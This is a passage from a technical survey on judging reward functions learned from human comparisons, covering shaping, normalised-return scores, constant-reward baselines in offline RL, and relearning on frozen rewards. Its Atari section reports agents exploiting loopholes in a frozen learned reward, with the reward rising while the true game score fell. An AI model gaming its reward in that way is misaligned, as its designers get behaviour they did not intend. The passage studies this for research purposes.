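If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All policies that start from the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer adds any other function of the states and actions, there is some environment in which the best policy for the new reward is not the best for the old one.

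The delivery van loses 1 point per move and gains 50 on arrival. If Φ is minus the number of moves still needed to reach the destination, and there is no discounting, a move in the right direction earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a move in the wrong direction earns −1 − 1 = −2. The van now gets useful information from its first move, whereas before, every move earned −1 until it happened to reach the destination. A van that starts ten moves away collects 10 extra points in total, whatever route it takes.

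The best possible potential is the return that an optimal policy would earn from each state onwards. The best action in every state then has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The agent only has to look one step ahead, but knowing this potential amounts to having already solved the task.

A reward fitted to comparisons can contain some shaping when the network is trained on only a few hundred answers. The network then has to extrapolate to most states, and it tends to give similar rewards to similar states, so states that lead up to success can receive some of the reward for success. Without discounting, shaping adds to a clip's total the potential of its last state minus that of its first. This would generally change which of two clips has the higher total, so a learned reward that reproduced every choice of an oracle would have no room for shaping.

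Christiano and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind in 2017, when agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 of a simulated teacher's answers did slightly better on the simulated robot tasks than agents trained on r. They thought the learned reward might be better shaped, because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that was usually followed by high reward.

Human teachers can add shaping of their own. For a four-legged robot called Ant, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and the people's answers led to better results than the simulated teacher's. The ground-truth reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful. On the driving game Enduro, the algorithm A3C learned little from the game's own score, because an agent that presses buttons at random rarely overtakes another car. People tended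 to reward any progress towards overtaking, and A3C did much better with their answers. Another algorithm, DQN, achieved comparable results with the game's own score, so using DQN as the reference would have removed most of the apparent advantage of the human answers.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put the general point in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which introduced what is now called the optimal reward problem. They separate the reward that an agent learns from and the measure by which its designer judges it, and ask which reward leads a given agent to the best result on the designer's measure. In the notation used here, let A(r̂) be the policy that the agent ends up with after training on r̂. The best reward in a set of candidates R is then

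$$\hat{r}^{*} = \arg\max_{\hat{r} \in R} J(A(\hat{r}))$$

where J is still the return under r. If r is among the candidates, the best candidate must do at least as well as r, so its plain ratio is at least 1 whenever returns are positive. How far above 1 it can go depends on the agent. An agent that always found the optimal policy would gain nothing from a substitute reward. One with limited time, memory or foresight might gain a great deal.

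In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal living on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The designer's measure counted only the time the animal wasn't hungry, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. They searched a large set of possible rewards and found that the best ones also rewarded the animal for not being thirsty. Such a reward is an incorrect copy of the designer's measure, which ignores thirst, but it produced animals that were hungry less often.

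So a higher normalised return need not indicate a more faithful copy of r. Metcalf and colleagues found some direct evidence on the quadruped that a learned reward can be easier to train on than r. They froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them with SAC, the algorithm that had also trained their reference policies. When the rewards had been learned from more than 200 answers, the new policies learned faster than policies trained on r, which surprised the researchers. Both groups started from scratch, so a head start can't explain the difference. But the advantage may shrink as training goes on. If the policies trained on r eventually caught up, training the reference for longer would bring the score back towards 1.

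### Scores for rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) made the difference between a reward for training and a reward for judging part of their scale. Their system, described in *Eureka*, has the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. The system trains policies on several candidates, measures the results with a ground-truth task metric, and gives the model a summary from which to write improved versions. For one group of tasks, they report a human-normalised score:

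$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{method}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sparse}})}{\left|J(\pi_{\text{human}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sparse}})\right|}$$

Here π_human is a policy trained on a reward that the task's developers wrote by hand, and π_sparse is one trained on the task metric. A policy trained on the ground-truth measure therefore gets 0 in *Eureka*, whereas it gets full marks in B-Pref. The difference makes sense because the metrics are often poor training signals, and the developers wrote their rewards to be better ones.

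The absolute value in the denominator makes a score of 1 misleading when the human-written reward does worse than the metric. If π_sparse earns 5 and π_human earns 4, the human reward scores −1 and a method that earns 6 scores 1. A score of 1 usually means that a method has equalled the human reward, but here the method has beaten it. The formula is also sensitive to small denominators. If π_sparse still earns 5 but π_human earns 5.1, a method that earns 6 scores 10.

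Over 29 robot tasks, *Eureka* reports that the model's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training settings favoured the human-written rewards, since the developers had tuned the settings for them. But the system used the task metric to choose among many candidates, which would be impossible on a task without a metric. The model's rewards often correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that outperformed them correlated negatively, so similarity to the reference policy's reward was a poor predictor of performance. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) also reported beating human-written rewards on robot tasks with R\*, a system that searches separately for a reward's structure and its numerical settings.

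### Giving both policies the same chance

When the reference is π_r, the comparison isolates the effect of the reward only if everything else about the training is the same. In B-Pref, the preference-trained agents start by practising with a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those they have already visited, for 10,000 steps with one algorithm and 32,000 with the other. This practice is mainly meant to give the teacher something worth comparing, but it may also help the robot learn to walk. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the reference agents the same practice. They also tuned the settings of every algorithm separately for each environment.

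Tuning matters because a setting that suits r̂ may not suit r. SAC, for example, maximises the reward plus α times a bonus for varied actions, where α is a constant. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so a learned reward could outperform r only because its scale suits the algorithm better. In B-Pref, the learned reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, while the Control Suite's own reward lies between 0 and 1. Some versions of SAC adjust α during training, which reduces this problem.

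The reference agent's one deliberate advantage is that it receives r at every step. An and colleagues note that this makes a comparison with their method unfair, since they had only 100 to 500 human answers per task. But when the score is used to judge a learned reward, it is supposed to measure this difference, so equalising it would remove what the score is for.

The choice of algorithm is harder to settle. An and colleagues used IQL to train policies on rewards learned from human answers. The table below shows those policies' scores on D4RL's scale, divided by the scores of two possible references. Both references were trained on r with the same recordings, one using IQL and the other CQL. Because all the scores share the same zero, each result is the anchored score with that reference as full marks.

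| Recordings | Score on D4RL's scale | Against IQL trained on r | Against CQL trained on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 42.3 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 67.8 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pen-human | 53.0 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| Kitchen-partial | 40.2 | 0.68 | 3.12 |
| Kitchen-mixed | 48.0 | 0.95 | 4.49 |

The third column is fairer because the numerator and denominator use the same algorithm, but a matched score can still mislead. On kitchen-mixed, a CQL policy trained on the learned reward scored 12.3 on D4RL's scale and one trained on r scored 10.7, so the matched score is 1.15. The learned reward therefore looks better with CQL than with IQL, although CQL produced a far worse policy. Here, the strongest available policy trained on r is the more informative reference.

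The same question comes up with SAC and PPO, the two algorithms in B-Pref. SAC reuses old experience and usually needs fewer steps, while PPO learns only from recent experience. Suppose that after the same number of steps, SAC trained on r earns a true return of 900 and PPO trained on r earns 600. A PPO policy trained on r̂ that also earns a true return of 600 scores 1.0 against PPO and 0.67 against SAC. With more training on r, the PPO reference might also reach 900, which would lower the score against PPO to 0.67. Lee and colleagues mark PPO's long-run performance with a separate line in B-Pref's learning curves, so readers can check how much the length of training matters.

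Metcalf and colleagues state that their main results are relative to SAC. Their fuller table also covers PrefPPO, a preference-based method built on PPO, but its caption doesn't name the reference algorithm. With 1,000 oracle answers about the walker, PrefPPO scores 1.0 in that table and PEBBLE, a method built on SAC, scores 0.85. However, Metcalf and colleagues left PrefPPO out of their experiments with camera images because it had performed poorly in the others. The most likely explanation is that they divided PrefPPO's returns by PPO's, in which case the two scores are on different scales and don't show that PrefPPO is better.

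## High scores from rewards that say nothing about the task

Even a fair score against a strong reference shows only that the policy trained on r̂ behaves well. It does not establish the second premise listed at the start, that r̂ caused this behaviour. Researchers can test that premise by training another policy on a reward that contains no information about the task, which serves as a placebo. On several popular benchmarks, this policy does as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward.

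### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that judging a reward by the policy trained on it can mislead. A good reward can score badly because the training algorithm failed to optimise it, and a bad one can score well because many rewards lead to the same behaviour in a given environment, though only a few match what the user wants. In the paper's example, an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward puts A first but ranks C above B. The agent goes to A and gets the maximum score, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

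Two rewards can produce the same path even when one rewards reaching the goal and the other penalises it. Suppose that a robot delivers parcels along a corridor to a room ten moves away. It can go forwards, go backwards or wait, and the episode ends when it enters the room or after 100 moves. Under r, the robot loses 1 point per move, including waiting, and gains 50 on arrival, so the best possible return is 40. Under r̂, it also loses 1 point per move, but it loses another 50 on arrival. Going straight to the room gives a return of −60 under r̂, while staying out of it gives −100. The best policy under r̂ is therefore to go straight to the room, which gives a return of 40 under r and a normalised return of 1.

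Now suppose somebody opens a cupboard one move from the start, and entering it ends the episode with no bonus or penalty. A robot trained on r still goes to the room. One trained on r̂ enters the cupboard, because it then loses 1 point under r̂ instead of 60, and its return under r is −1. This difference did not appear in the original corridor because the robot had no other way to end the episode early.

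Gleave and colleagues also describe an extreme case, an environment in which every action leads to a randomly chosen state. All policies then earn the same expected return, so every reward function gets the top score. They concluded that researchers should compare reward functions directly, and proposed a distance called EPIC for doing so. But the usual method, which they call the rollout test, is still common, so it matters how close real benchmarks come to this extreme.

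### Replacing the reward with a constant

In 2023, Shin and colleagues checked this for D4RL before testing their own learned rewards on it. They replaced every reward in D4RL's recordings with zero, or with the average reward of the whole dataset. Then they trained policies on the altered recordings with advantage-weighted regression and measured the policies' returns under r.

One of the tasks uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards as fast as possible without falling over. On recordings of a moderately good policy, called hopper-medium, training on the true reward produced a return of 1,152.1 and training on the constant produced 1,192.8. A random policy earned 18.3. On the scale that Shin and colleagues used for learned rewards, where the true reward scores 100, the constant reward scores

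$$100 \times \frac{1192.8 - 18.3}{1152.1 - 18.3} \approx 104$$

The result was very different on Maze2D, in which the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target. In the medium maze, the true reward led to a return of 134.6, while the constant reward led to 30.5, below the random policy's 44.8.

The table compares the constant reward with the rewards that Shin and colleagues learned from an oracle's answers to questions chosen in five ways. The constant reward's scores are calculated from the returns. All results are averages of three runs.

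| Recordings | Return, true reward | Return, constant reward | Score of constant reward | Scores of the five learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 103.6 | 89.4 to 93.6 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 108.0 | 94.6 to 103.5 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 to 100.0 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | 79.6 | 84.4 to 113.7 |
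| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 12.8 | 61.3 to 93.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | −15.9 | 44.4 to 86.4 |

On hopper-medium, a learned reward scored 93.6, but a constant reward scored higher, so the result is weak evidence for the learned reward. The best score on Maze2D-medium is lower, at 86.4, but it is much stronger evidence because the agent fails there without useful rewards. Shin and colleagues also asked six volunteers to teach the target in this maze by comparing clips. Using their answers, the best version of the method scored 122.6, which is hard to explain by anything other than the learned reward.

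The mazes differ from the hopper because of their recordings. The hopper recordings all show a robot hopping forwards, so an agent that copies them will hop forwards too. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to one random place after another, and only the reward identifies which place is the goal.

To decide which datasets were worth using, Shin and colleagues calculated how much performance the agent loses without a useful reward. Write J_true, J_avg and J_zero for the returns after training on each reward. Their degradation percentage is

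$$100 \times \frac{\max\left(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\, 0\right)}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})}$$

If the random policy does worst, as it usually does, this is 100 minus the score of the better uninformative reward, with negative results set to zero. Hopper-medium gets 0% and Maze2D-medium 86.3%. Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20%, to leave learned rewards enough room to show an improvement, and kept five of the 17 datasets in their table for their main experiments.

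Two of the five are doubtful. HalfCheetah-random is right on the threshold, at 20.0%. The kitchen-complete dataset gets 25%, but its returns with the true reward and with zero rewards are both 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. The 25% must come from a difference of less than 0.1 in an average of three runs, on a task where a complete solution earns 4.

### What the algorithm learns from the recordings

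Advantage-weighted regression can do well without a useful reward because it is a modified form of imitation. For each recorded action, it takes the return R that followed and compares it with V(s), an estimate of the usual return from that state. It then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ is a constant that controls how much the weights differ. If all the rewards are zero, then R and V(s) are zero as well, and every action gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is ordinary imitation, known as behavioural cloning. If the recordings come from an expert, the result is a policy that acts like an expert.

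A constant reward other than zero can make the policy favour some recorded actions over others. Suppose every step earns 1 point and the recordings contain two different actions from the same state. After one action the hopper stayed up for 900 more steps, and after the other it fell after 100. Without discounting, the returns are 900 and 100, and V(s) is 500. With λ at 400, the first action gets a weight of 2.72 and the second a weight of 0.37, so the policy learns mostly from the action that kept the hopper upright. As Shin and colleagues note, the end of an episode reveals information about the task. With a constant of −1, the weights would be swapped, and the policy would learn mostly from the action that preceded the fall.

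This fits the hopper results. On hopper-medium, the positive constant reward led to a return of 1,192.8, against 963.6 for zero rewards. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the two rewards should give nearly the same return there. On the medium recordings they do, with 3,984.4 and 3,898.3. But each average covers only three runs, so this is weak support. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings, the returns were 401.7 and 560.5, a large gap that episode length can't explain.

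### Staying inside the recordings

Imitation alone can't explain the results of Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used to choose settings, with five offline algorithms on a wide range of simulated robot tasks. Besides the true reward, they used three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward multiplied by −1. The table shows the results on hopper-medium with ATAC, one of the strongest of the five algorithms. The scores are averages of ten runs on D4RL's scale, and the normalised returns are calculated from them.

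| Training | D4RL score | Normalised return | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 1.00 | 808 steps |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1.11 | 1,000 steps |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 1.09 | 999 steps |
| ATAC, negated reward | 91.5 | 1.08 | 998 steps |
| Behavioural cloning | 53.3 | 0.63 | 541 steps |

The negated reward, which favours the opposite of the task, has a normalised return of 1.08. The policies trained on wrong rewards also did far better than the recorded behaviour, which scored 44.3 and lasted 457 steps on average.

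Li and colleagues attribute this to how offline algorithms handle actions that are missing from the recordings. An agent that learns only from recordings can't try an action to see what happens. If it relied on its estimates alone, it would tend to choose unrecorded actions whose value it had overestimated. Many offline algorithms therefore use *pessimism*, which means that they treat anything outside the recordings as the worst case or close to it.

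Pessimism leads to what Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, where r̃ is whatever reward the recordings carry:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \tilde{r}(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le 0$$

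The cost c is 1 for state-action pairs outside the range of the recordings and 0 otherwise. Since costs are never negative, the constraint requires the policy to stay within that range for the whole episode. The reward only determines which of the policies that meet the constraint is best. If r̃ is zero everywhere, they are all equally good, and the algorithm may return any of them.

The argument for the hopper is that recordings stop when the robot falls, so they contain nothing about what happens afterwards. The algorithm treats situations outside the recordings as very bad, so the agent has to avoid falls and any position from which a fall is inevitable. Behavioural cloning does not avoid them in this way, because it copies all the recorded actions, including those that led to falls. In hopper-medium, a recording's return is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that survives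 to the end is nearly always a good one under r.

The same argument applies to the negated reward. Suppose that every recorded step has a negative reward no lower than −1, and that the algorithm treats any step outside the recordings as one whose reward could be −10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from staying inside the recordings forever is at least −100, while the return from staying outside forever could be −1,000. The agent therefore stays inside, even though every reward there is negative.

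When a recording marks a fall as the end of the episode, the algorithm treats the fallen state as known, and the agent can stay inside the recordings by falling. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2D data before training on the wrong rewards. To check that the deletion wasn't responsible for the high scores, they also trained on the true reward with the same steps deleted. ATAC then scored 88.1, still lower than the scores from all three wrong rewards.

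They also chose the settings separately for each dataset and reward, by comparing up to four combinations under the true reward. Someone with only a zero reward couldn't make this comparison, so the scores for wrong rewards are somewhat inflated. But choosing among at most four combinations is very unlikely to provide enough information for a robot to learn to hop.

When episodes end on failure, the long recordings are the good ones. When episodes end on success, the good recordings are short, but an agent can still do well with the wrong reward. Li and colleagues marked the end of each successful recording in Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, so that the algorithm treated success as a state in which the agent could remain forever. Failed recordings stopped after 500 steps. When the arm had to insert a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated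 one, while behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time. Li and colleagues note that Meta-World's original settings don't end episodes on success, and that recordings made with those settings would generally not help the agent in this way.

### Measuring the bias in a dataset

Li and colleagues say that recordings have a *positive bias* if policies that stay within them do well under r whatever reward the agent was trained on. They estimate the strength of this bias as

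$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat{J}^{*}}{\max\left(\hat{J}^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\, 0\right)}$$

where Ĵ\* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three are the returns under r after training on the wrong rewards. If the worst of these policies earns nothing, the estimate is 1. If even the worst does as well as the best possible policy, the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

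With D4RL's expert score of 100 as the best possible result, ATAC's scores give an estimate of about 12 for the medium recordings of Hopper, where the lowest of the three scores was 91.5. The estimate for the medium recordings of HalfCheetah is only 1.7, because the negated reward led to a score of 41.4. For the expert recordings of Hopper and Walker2D, the estimate is infinite. If an optimal policy made all the recordings, an agent can stay within them only by behaving optimally, so the reward makes no difference.

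An uninformative reward can still get a high score when the bias is low. On HalfCheetah's medium recordings, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and 43.1 with zero rewards, which is about the same as behavioural cloning. The zero reward's normalised return is therefore 0.84, because the true reward added little to what the agent could get by imitation.

The degradation percentage of Shin and colleagues is therefore more useful for judging learned rewards. It compares the true reward with the best of the uninformative ones, so a dataset passes only if they all do badly. The bias estimate uses the worst of the three wrong rewards, so a dataset can look safe because the negated reward failed, even if a constant reward would have done well.

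### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies seem to contradict each other on the medium-replay datasets, which contain recordings from all stages of an agent's training and so include both clumsy and competent behaviour. Shin and colleagues found that the reward made almost no difference, with degradation percentages of 0% for Hopper and 4.6% for HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues found that the reward mattered a good deal on Hopper and Walker2D, and explained that such varied recordings show many ways to survive, not all of them good. Their scores for hopper-medium-replay are below. "Falls deleted" refers to the true reward with the final step of each fall removed, as it was for the wrong rewards.

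| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Decision transformer | 84.0 | – | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of algorithm. With the true reward, ATAC and PSPI reached the level of D4RL's expert on these recordings, while advantage-weighted regression earned 1,045.6. The hopper gets 1 point per step for staying upright, so it could earn about 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. Advantage-weighted regression gained so little from the true reward that its score had little room to fall when the researchers removed that reward.

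The HalfCheetah results support the same conclusion. Shin and colleagues' return of 4,138.2 with the true reward converts to a score of 35.6 on D4RL's scale. Behavioural cloning, which uses no rewards, scored 35.9 on the same task in Li and colleagues' experiments. ATAC scored 47.4 with the true reward and 33.7 with zero rewards. So a reward can improve what an algorithm learns from these recordings, but advantage-weighted regression didn't benefit from the true reward. Shin and colleagues' low percentages reflect this algorithm as much as the data.

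These experiments can't show how much IQL and CQL depend on the reward in tasks where the robot can fall. In the table, both look more sensitive to the reward than the other algorithms because their scores collapse with all three wrong rewards, but the scores collapse just as badly with the true reward once the falls are missing. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without marked endings. CQL also collapsed on the medium Walker2D recordings, where it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but only 2.1 with the true reward and no falls.

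The decision transformer, which learns to predict actions from recordings and a target return, is at the other extreme. On hopper-medium, its scores with the true reward and the three wrong rewards were all between 62.4 and 63.5. If a researcher used it there to compare two learned rewards, both would probably score about as well as the true reward.

### Endings as a hidden reward in online training

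An agent that learns by acting in the environment has no recorded data to stay close to, and if all episodes have the same length, a constant reward gives it the same return whatever it does. But if episodes can end early, the agent can change its return by changing how long they last.

In Walker2D, an episode ends when the robot falls. With a constant reward of 1 per step, a robot that falls after 100 steps earns 100, and one that stays up for the full 1,000 steps earns 1,000, so the agent learns to stay upright. If it stands still, it gets the normalised return of about a third noted earlier, although the constant reward contains no information about walking. With a constant reward of −1, the best policy is to fall as soon as possible, because every extra step lowers the total.

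When success ends the episode, a constant reward has to be negative rather than positive to produce the right behaviour. An agent that loses 1 point per move will look for the quickest way to finish, which is what the designer wants in a maze with a single exit. But if the delivery van lost 1 point per move and had no other rewards, it would head for the destination or a sheep, whichever was nearer, because reaching either one ends the episode.

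Shin and colleagues cite Freire and colleagues, who built a set of diagnostic tasks called DERAIL in 2020 and warned that hiding the reward of a standard benchmark isn't enough, because a learned reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often sufficient to imitate the policies.

This is awkward for rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of r̂. The designer of the reward network decides whether r̂ is positive or negative on average, often for unrelated reasons. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses a network whose output for each step is between 0 and 2, because its formula for predicting people's choices needs positive totals. Christiano and colleagues instead shifted their rewards to a mean of zero. In an online task that ends when the robot falls, the first design would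 encourage the agent to stay upright before anyone had compared any behaviour, and the second would not. Any difference between the two rewards in normalised return would then partly reflect these choices of zero point.

Fixed-length episodes, like those of the DeepMind Control Suite, remove this problem, but other factors can still affect the score. In B-Pref, for example, the final score doesn't show how much of the walking came from the agents' early practice. Training a policy with the same practice and then a constant reward would show how much.

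### Reporting an uninformative reward beside the learned one

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to show how much of its performance comes from the reward and how much from the data. The equivalent for a learned reward is to report its score alongside that of a constant or zero reward. Both runs have to use the same algorithm, data, episode endings and method of choosing settings, since each of these affects how well an uninformative reward does.

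For example, An and colleagues' learned reward for HalfCheetah-medium-replay had a normalised return of 0.95 with IQL. Li and colleagues trained IQL on the same dataset with zero rewards and scored 36.1, which is a normalised return of 0.81 against An and colleagues' reference score of 44.3. HalfCheetah episodes can't end in a fall, so deleted falls are not a concern. The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap between 0.81 and 1. That is still a good result, though the comparison is only approximate because the scores come from two laboratories.

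The formula could account for this by assigning zero to the uninformative reward instead of the random policy. This works well where the reward matters, but the denominator becomes tiny where it doesn't. On HalfCheetah's medium recordings, the constant reward scores 97.5 on Shin and colleagues' scale, and the five learned rewards score between 94.4 and 103.0. On the new scale, the learned rewards would range from −1.2 to 2.2, and nearly all of that spread could be noise. Reporting the two scores separately is safer, because readers can then see that the dataset can't be used to tell a good reward from a useless one.

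Researchers can also avoid such datasets. Choi and colleagues cite both studies as their reason for not relying on D4RL, which most earlier work on offline preference-based learning had used. They recorded new data in Meta-World and the Control Suite, and their results show that on many of these tasks the recordings aren't enough without a good reward. IQL learned to close a box 93% of the time with the true reward, 10% with a standard reward network trained on 500 answers, and 52% with their own method.

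The drawer-opening results in the same table are less clear. The success rate was 100% with the true reward, 98% with the standard network and 99% with the paper's own method. Both learned rewards may have been excellent, or almost any reward might have been enough to open the drawer. A run with zero rewards would help to settle this. A low score for some learned reward can only partly replace that run, because a misleading reward can do worse than a constant one, as the negated rewards did on hopper-medium-replay.

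The standard scales still don't include uninformative rewards. The 2026 work on Peng's Q(λ) puts a random policy at zero. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put an existing policy at zero, which is a more demanding baseline. But because that policy existed before training, it can't show how much the training would have achieved with an uninformative reward.

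## Whether the learned reward can train a new policy

In most preference-based training, r̂ and the policy develop together, and researchers score the resulting policy. The third premise listed at the start concerns a new policy that starts from random weights and trains only on the finished r̂. To test that premise, researchers have to freeze r̂, train such a policy and score it under r, a procedure called relearning.

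Suppose that the computer refits r̂ K times. The original policy, π_K, has trained on r̂₁, then on r̂₂, and so on up to r̂_K. The new policy is A(r̂_K), where A(r̂) is again the policy that an agent ends up with after training on r̂. The two scores are

$$\text{usual score} = \frac{J(\pi_K)}{J(\pi_r)} \qquad\qquad \text{relearning score} = \frac{J(A(\hat{r}_K))}{J(\pi_r)}$$

The original policy and a new policy trained on r̂_K can earn different returns because the original can already walk by the time r̂_K is used. Early in training, when the walker cannot yet walk, r̂ learns from the answers that an upright torso is better than a fallen one. By the last round, nearly every new clip shows a brisk walk, and r̂ is mostly fitting small differences in speed. If r̂ has become unreliable about a robot lying on its back, the original policy is unaffected because it no longer falls, but a new policy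 starts out falling and depends on those rewards to improve.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is an extreme case. A classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the classifier classifies as the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if this training succeeds completely, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward has then trained an expert policy as it changed, but the final reward is the same for every state and action.

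The distinction matters less for the offline experiments described above. Shin and colleagues, for example, finished learning each reward before training a policy on it, so their usual score already measured how well the reward could train a new policy, though one that stays close to the recordings.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports an early relearning test. The researchers first trained agents on nine games, with a simulated teacher that gave up to 6,800 answers per game. They then froze the reward network from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, although a finished reward ought to make a game easier to learn. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They over-optimised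 the learned reward, which rose during training while the game score fell sharply.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from simulated answers matched the true one reasonably well over the play of a successfully trained agent, so a poor fit to the original agent's play doesn't explain this. The new agents found other behaviour that r̂ rewarded too highly. If an original agent had found the same loophole, the teacher would soon have seen clips of it, and the teacher's answers would have lowered its reward at the next refit. The researchers saw persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback, and concluded that a teacher should stay involved throughout training. That is sensible advice for producing a good player, but it also means that the original agent's score measures r̂ together with the teacher's continuing corrections, which anyone who receives only the finished r̂ will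 not have.

### More training for the policy, a worse reward for its successors

The experiments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focus on relearning. They use a version of HalfCheetah and a stochastic teacher like the one in B-Pref. Each run uses 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds.

The experiment varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, which gave total budgets of 1 million to 8 million steps. The number of answers stayed the same. For each budget, McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten resulting rewards and trained five new policies on each. The new policies used the same algorithm (SAC) and settings as the original ones.

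Larger budgets raised the return of the original policies but lowered the return of the new ones. The usual score therefore ranks the rewards in the wrong order for training new policies. A researcher who used it to choose a budget would pick 8 million steps, which produced the worst rewards for that purpose.

Each budget had 50 new policies but only ten rewards, and policies trained on the same reward share its faults. If nearly all the variation came from the rewards, a confidence interval that treated the 50 policies as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A repeat of the test could avoid this by averaging the five policies for each reward and calculating the interval from the ten averages.

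McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is which clips the teacher compares. In a run with 8 million steps, most of the clips come from after the robot has learned to run well. In the example they plot, the clips cluster at high true rewards, with few from the transition between bad running and good. The clips from a run with 1 million steps are spread much more evenly. The reward network from the longer run may therefore overfit to good running and give poor guidance to a policy that can't run yet.

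They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the results, but the experiment changed the budget and the mixture of clips at the same time. Adding comparisons of clumsy running to the 8-million-step runs would test the hypothesis more directly. The effect also didn't appear in a simple grid of 100 cells, where the agent had to reach one corner. Longer training of the original policy didn't harm the new ones there. McKinney and colleagues think the grid may be too easy to show the effect. The original policy either finds the best behaviour under r̂ in every round, in which case a new policy can only match it, or explores so little that reward learning fails.

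### Two rooms and five reward networks

Their other main experiment shows how a learned reward can fail in places that the original policy rarely visits. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the teacher had few clips of the outside room to compare, and the reward networks gave some cells in that room unjustifiably high rewards.

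McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, using either a single reward network or the average of five, each fitted to a different resampling of the answers. The original policies scored about the same either way. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

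Averaging helps because the networks give similar rewards where they have data and make different mistakes where they don't. Suppose the best visited cell has a learned reward of 10, and a network's rewards for 200 unvisited cells are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 will be about 11 on average, so the agent will tend to go to an unvisited cell. The average of five such networks has a standard deviation of 1.8, and its highest value will be about 5, so the agent will stay in the visited cells. Real networks make partly similar mistakes, so averaging them helps less than in this example.

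This doesn't show that an ensemble would have fixed the HalfCheetah rewards, each of which was a single network. If the data lacks clips of clumsy running, all five networks may give poor guidance to policies that have just started training. The two-room test was harsher in one respect, because it computed the new policies from the complete map of learned rewards. A policy that had to explore might never have found the false reward outside.

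Relearning can also go well, as it did with some of the rewards that Metcalf and colleagues froze on the quadruped.

### Retraining on rewards learned from demonstrations

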